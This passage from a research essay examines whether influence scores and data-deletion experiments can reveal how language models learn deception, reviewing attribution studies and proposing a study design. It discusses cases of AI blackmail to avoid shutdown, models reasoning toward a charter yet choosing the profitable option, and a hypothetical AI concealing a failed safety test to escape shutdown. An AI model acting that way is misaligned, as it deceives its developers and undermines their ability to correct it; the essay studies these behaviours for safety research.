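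They also tested whether the model would follow rules it had only read about. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. For the other two, the charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. Cook and colleagues had likewise found that models could carry out described procedures only after training that connected other descriptions with examples.

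These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because describing a rule differs from giving a reason to follow it. The charter was also fictional, so the model couldn't have learned about it anywhere else. Claude's pretraining text would have contained many discussions of honesty, coercion and authority, which may be why so little advice had such a large effect.

### Whether good conduct transfers as a procedure

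The advice result is hard to explain as recall, because a conversation about a power grid doesn't show how an AI should act when it discovers an affair. Something more general must have carried over, possibly a procedure for making ethical decisions in which the model lists its options, identifies who has the authority to decide, and rejects anything coercive. The appendix contains a response of this kind, in which the model considers five options, notes that the company's leaders have approved the shutdown, and decides to comply.

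The model could also have learned a character. Someone who gives careful advice about other people's dilemmas is unlikely to be a blackmailer, so training on the advice might make the model expect to play a more decent assistant. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing a fact on which the reasoning depends. If a junior employee had ordered the shutdown without permission, a model applying the procedure should alert the company's leaders, while one that had only learned to play a docile assistant would probably comply. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a test like this.

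A model's stated reasons can't settle the question either. When Baines and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning it on examples, its reasoning trace often narrowed down the options using ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but the model then picked the most profitable ship anyway.

Even if good conduct transfers as a procedure, deception might not. The Anthropic experiments changed how often models misbehaved but didn't measure whether the models became worse at misleading people when told to. Blackmail is a strategic output because it aims to change what the executive does, but it doesn't require a lie, because the affair it threatens to expose is real.

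A closer test would train one model on examples of lies and another on the reasoning behind them, then compare how well they deceive people in unfamiliar situations. The misaligned documents that Tice and colleagues used explain why the AI misbehaved, but the researchers had no version without the explanations for comparison.

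## What influence scores can show about deception

Suppose researchers had a perfect influence score for every training document, and a novel about a clerk who hides a lost ledger had the most influence on the bookkeeping model's message to the manager. The novel might have given the model a script to adapt, taught it what frightened employees are like, or been one of thousands of examples from which it learned how to mislead people. Even perfect scores measure only how much each document mattered, so the scores for one lie couldn't show what the model learned from the novel. Comparing the scores for many lies would be more useful, because each of the three views predicts a different pattern.

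A more basic problem with real scores is that a ranking in which no document stands out has several possible explanations. The model may have used a general procedure, the search may have missed the document that mattered, or the scores may be too inaccurate to pick it out. A complete search would rule out a missed document. Chang and colleagues ran one for their 8-billion-parameter model, which required storing 87 terabytes of compressed gradients for 365 million passages. Inaccurate scores are harder to rule out because nobody knows the correct ranking for a lie.

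### A small push on the finished model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the original influence formula, which assumes a single best fit, performs poorly in practice. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as the answer to a different problem:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon\,L(x,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\right]$$

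Here θˢ stands for the finished model's parameters, and *D*ᵢ measures how far the predictions on training document *i* have moved from the finished model's. The problem is to lower the loss *L* on document *x* without changing the predictions on the *N* training documents much or moving the parameters far. ε sets how much *x* counts, and λ is the damping term. The influence score estimates how fast the completion's log-probability starts to change as ε rises from zero. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped formula is exact for this local response but only roughly predicts the result of retraining.

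A document that mattered a lot early in training may therefore get a low score. In the same way, a book that taught a woman to read at five would barely improve her reading today. Grosse and colleagues checked that EK-FAC estimates the local response well, but they did not check whether the local response captures how the model learned.

Influence scores probably miss some of the most interesting changes. The calculation assumes that the model's outputs change in proportion to changes in its parameters, which fails when several parts of the network have to develop together. Suppose deceiving someone takes two abilities, working out what she knows and choosing words to suit, and a model's skill is the product of their strengths. While both are at 0, strengthening either one alone leaves the skill at 0, so no document gets any credit. In the finished model both are at 1, and documents get credit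 for what they would add at that point, so the documents that started to develop the abilities may get very little.

The same example shows why adding up scores is risky. Suppose the first ability would have reached only 0.5 without one family of documents, and the second only 0.5 without another. Added together, the scores predict that removing both families would destroy the skill, but the product would still be 0.25. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought the method to deep learning, left open how to estimate the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* still warns that the scores of individual documents don't add up to a group effect, so the effect of deleting a family has to be measured by experiment.

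### Comparisons with retraining

Researchers have checked influence scores against retraining for years, often with disappointing results. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues examined five doubtful assumptions behind the method and found ways to deal with most of them. They could not resolve one problem. Training runs diverge after a small change in the data, which limits how well any score can predict the result of retraining.

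In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made an early criticism of using influence functions on language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether the training example that ranked highest for a harmful reply was also harmful. They compared three gradient-based methods with a simpler one that looks for training examples that produce similar activity inside the model.

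| Harmful share of the examples | Gradient-based methods: correct | Similar internal activity: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% to 95.0% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% to 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% to 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row, picking an example at random would have worked at least as well as the gradient-based methods. For a reply about how to commit insider trading, those methods ranked an example about recycling paper or linear regression highest, while the simpler method's top-ranked example was about identity theft.

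When used to find training examples of the same type as the query, the gradient-based methods were right at least 94% of the time for arithmetic problems, but at most 44% of the time for sentences expressing an emotion. So a method that works on the kind of mathematics that Ruis and colleagues studied could still fail on lies.

These results may understate how well influence functions work in general. Li, Zhao and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC, and they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters. They also assumed that the most influential example must be of the same type as the reply, which favors any method that looks for similarity. But when they trained new models on the examples each method chose, the simpler method still did better on two of the three tasks.

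They also argue that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Harmful and harmless examples moved the parameters equally far from their starting point, but only the harmful ones made the model comply with dangerous requests. This is a weaker objection, because an influence score depends on the direction of a change as well as its size.

### Following the training run

Newer methods replay the training run and estimate how a change at one step would have affected the final model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with real runs in which they left one example out of a single step. They found that existing methods assumed a simpler rule for updating the parameters than AdamW, which most developers use.

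When each training step was small, correcting this raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.33 to 0.67 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With steps 12 times larger, the corrected method reached only 0.28. Errors also build up over the training steps after the model sees an example, so the estimates are most accurate for text from late in training. A model probably starts learning to track what people know early in pretraining, so the documents that taught it would have the least reliable scores.

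A document's effect can reverse during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a very small network on the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example of a dog helped it learn about sparrows. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example hindered that learning. The researchers also removed examples for short periods, and this did the most damage when their method had estimated the strongest influence.

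Similar reversals appeared in Pythia language models. Very early in training, examples of opening brackets helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa, but they soon hindered it as the model learned to tell the two apart. A method that adds up influence over the whole run could cancel out such effects. For example, text about negotiation might first help a model understand what other people believe and later make it more inclined to answer honestly. The text's total score for a lie could then be close to zero even if the model couldn't have learned to lie without it.

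### Methods that disagree

Different methods can rank the same documents very differently, so we lack the reassurance, however partial, that agreement between them would give. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five fine-tuning datasets. Rankings that used gradients had a negligible correlation with those that used a separate model's judgment of how similar two texts are. Even adding the curvature correction to a plain comparison of gradients produced a ranking that correlated little with the original.

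Schoenegger and Roth read some of the examples that the methods treated as similar, though they didn't test which methods were right. They found refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of when a model's training data ends, which are alike only in being stock replies. A ranking for the bookkeeping model's lie could likewise be full of brief, reassuring messages, most of them true.

Evidence also suggests that influence can reflect how a model works and not just how its text looks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model had learned two arithmetic tasks using separate internal mechanisms, and researchers could tell from influence which mechanism each example relied on. When Paulo and colleagues retrained models on different pieces of bad advice, their influence scores predicted which pieces would cause more misalignment.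 The scores are therefore worth calculating for deception if researchers check them by retraining.

### Influential documents that don't state the fact

Because influential documents often leave out the fact in question, a missing answer doesn't prove that a model used a procedure. None of these top-ranked passages from the study by Chang and colleagues states the answer:

| Question | Model's answer | Top-ranked passage |
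|---|---|---|
| What was Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema's native language? | Dutch | A statement that he was born in Amsterdam |
| Where did Alemayehu Shumye die? | Addis Ababa | A biography of a professor in California who is also called Alemayehu |
| Where did the Munich Symphony Orchestra originate? | Germany | Details of a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam |
| Where was Cadillac formed? | Detroit | An advertisement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia |

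The first passage supports a reasonable inference. The second suggests that the model was guessing from a name, and the last is probably noise.

For facts whose two names appear together in at least 10,000 documents, fewer of the top-ranked passages stated the fact than for moderately common facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the very common facts so early that passages stating them had little effect by the end of training. If so, a model trained on thousands of stories about office cover-ups might show hardly any influence from them. A ranking with no cover-ups in it could mean that the model used a general procedure, guessed from loosely related text, or had learned such stories early in training.

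### Toxic text and the word "the"

Scores for whole documents can also mislead when the target is a kind of behavior. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and ranked the documents by their average influence on a varied set of toxic completions. They then removed the most influential documents and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at ordinary text. An ordinary filter, which removed documents that a classifier labeled toxic, reduced the average toxicity of the model's worst outputs by 39%.

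Many high-scoring documents were full of punctuation and common words such as "the", which make almost any completion more likely. Scoring whole documents can also miss a toxic sentence in a long, otherwise harmless page. So the researchers subtracted each document's influence on non-toxic completions and scored each token separately. They then penalized the model during training for predicting the selected tokens, about 2% of the total. The toxicity measure fell from 0.56 to 0.10.

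That large improvement doesn't prove that the model had learned its toxicity from those tokens, because penalizing an insult makes the model less likely to use it no matter where the model first learned it.

The problem is probably worse for deception, since a lie may contain no suspicious words. Researchers would have to subtract the influence on an honest reply to the same question, much as Paulo and colleagues did with aligned and misaligned answers.

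### One strategy in three settings

A better study would start with deceptive outputs that share a strategy but little else. One suitable strategy is to say something true while leaving out the fact that matters:

- **A sale.** The seller of a used car mentions its new brakes but not its failing gearbox.
- **A card game.** A player shows an opponent one weak card and keeps quiet about a strong one.
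- **A shutdown.** An AI system lists the safety tests it passed but omits the one it failed, which would lead its developers to shut it down.

One set of prompts would state the facts and the stakes without suggesting the tactic. A second set would tell the model to mislead the listener. Comparing the two would help separate a model's inclination to deceive from its ability to do so.

Each deceptive reply would need an honest control with the same layout and wording, but including the fact that the deceptive reply leaves out. The story-like controls would keep the setting's characters and drama, but nobody would mislead anyone. In one, an AI awaiting shutdown might talk about the people it has worked with. If the influence scores for the shutdown lie closely matched the scores for this control, they would probably reflect the subject rather than the deception.

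The researchers would sort the training documents into four families before looking at any scores. AI stories would include essays and news reports about misbehaving machines, each marked for whether the machine deceives anyone. Human deception would cover fraud cases, bluffing and family secrets. General strategic text, such as negotiation guides and chess commentary, would involve planning around other people but not deceiving them. Unrelated text might consist of recipes and gardening advice. Comparing whole families makes sense because family patterns carried over between training runs in the arithmetic experiments by Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, while the rankings of individual blocks did not.

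The researchers would also need to test whether their method can distinguish a recalled script from a general procedure. They could plant both in a small model's training data. For the script, they might add many copies of one story in which a lighthouse computer hides a cracked lens in an unusual way. For the procedure, they could add hundreds of examples of an invented trick, with different characters and settings. The story should dominate the ranking for a lie that follows its plot, while a lie that uses the trick should have a flatter ranking, with similar scores across settings. If the method couldn't distinguish the two, a flat ranking for an ordinary lie would be very weak evidence of a general procedure.

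Finally, they would remove each family, retrain the model several times and compare the retrained models with ones that had lost the same amount of unrelated text. Unlearning would take less compute but would be less reliable because, as *Position* (2026) warns, the influence of training examples can persist as general behavior.

### What each view predicts

| Measurement | General procedure | Recalled stories | Expected character |
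|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between lies in different settings | High | Low | Low unless the speakers are alike |
| Top documents | Deception and strategy in many settings | A few scenes close to the one in the prompt | Text about that kind of speaker, including scenes without lies |
| Removing AI stories that contain deception | Little change | Much less deception in the shutdown setting, even on instruction | Less inclination to deceive in the shutdown setting, but the same ability |
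| Removing other AI stories | Little change | Little change | A change in inclination in the shutdown setting |
| Removing human deception | Less ability in all three settings | Less deception in the sale and the card game | Less inclination in the sale and the card game |
| Removing general strategic text | Somewhat less ability in all three settings | Little change | Little change in inclination |

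The real result could easily be a mixture. Here is an example in which **all the numbers are invented**. Suppose lies in different settings have an average correlation of 0.40 after the researchers subtract the influence on honest replies, while their correlation with the story-like controls is only 0.05. After retraining, the models mislead the listener this often:

| Text removed | Sale | Card game | Shutdown | Shutdown, told to mislead |
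|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 60% | 65% | 40% | 80% |
| AI stories | 59% | 66% | 22% | 79% |
| Human deception | 42% | 45% | 27% | 51% |
| General strategic text | 55% | 58% | 36% | 70% |

Removing text about human deception makes the model worse at misleading people in the shutdown setting, although none of that text is about AI. This suggests the model learned a transferable method of deception from stories about people. Removing AI stories nearly halves how often the model deceives in the shutdown setting without being told to, but barely affects its success when told to mislead. These stories seem to make the model more inclined to deceive, as the character view predicts. If the model had been reciting AI stories, removing them should have sharply lowered the 80% in the last column.

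With 200 prompts in each cell, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The drops of 4 to 7 points in the last row could therefore be due to chance, and differences between training runs would add uncertainty.

### Results that would stay ambiguous

If no deletion made any difference, the families of text might be able to replace one another. A model that can learn to mislead people from either fraud cases or AI stories would lose little if researchers removed only one of them, so they would have to remove the families in pairs as well. Removing human deception completely would also be hard, because it appears in novels, court reports, jokes and gossip, and the model might need only a small fraction of this text.

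If deception fell after every deletion, the model might just have become worse at following conversations. The researchers would need to check that it could still answer questions about the scene and persuade people honestly.

Subtracting the honest controls could also hide a general procedure. A seller who discloses a fault and one who conceals it both must consider what the buyer knows. If the model uses the same method for both, subtracting the honest reply's scores would cancel much of that method's influence and leave mainly what makes the model choose concealment. The researchers should therefore examine the scores before and after the subtraction. A high correlation between the scores for honest and deceptive replies would fit a general procedure for communicating, but it would also fit shared wording, so they would have to repeat the test with very different phrasing.

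Influence scores for lies in different settings could also be highly correlated if the model were following a flexible script about someone with a secret, so the researchers would need to test unusual combinations of facts too.

When the scores and the deletions disagree, the explanation may be wrong or the scores may be inaccurate. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the scores, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* suggests retraining small models and comparing the results with those of methods that follow the training run. Retraining is practical for small models, but they may not be capable of the kind of deception researchers most want to explain.

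### After post-training

The proposed study is simplest for a model that has only been pretrained. But people mostly use models that have also been fine-tuned and trained with reinforcement learning, which can change whether and how they deceive.

Grosse and colleagues explain that fine-tuning is hard to trace because many different sets of parameters would fit a small fine-tuning dataset, and which one the model ends up with depends on what it learned in pretraining. Current influence methods don't account for this.

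Reinforcement learning makes influence harder to measure because the model also learns from its own attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer trains a sales agent over 10,000 attempts and rewards it for closing deals. Stories about crooked salesmen have raised the chance that it tries a misleading pitch on each attempt from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. It will try such a pitch about ten times, whereas without the stories it would probably never try one, and the rewards could turn the pitch into a habit. The stories would then have been decisive, but the agent would have learned most of its technique from its own successful pitches, so an influence score calculated at the end of training might be close to zero for the stories.

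Deng and colleagues leave open whether their findings about errors apply to reinforcement learning. Researchers could avoid relying on scores for this stage if they gave every retrained model the same post-training and measured deception before and after. Both measurements matter because Tice and colleagues found that text about misaligned AI could make a finished assistant behave better or worse, depending on when the model saw it.

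Even with the same tasks and rewards, the retrained models would make different attempts and so learn from different text. Researchers would need to repeat reinforcement learning several times for each deletion to tell whether a change in deception came from the missing documents or from a lie that happened to be rewarded early in training.
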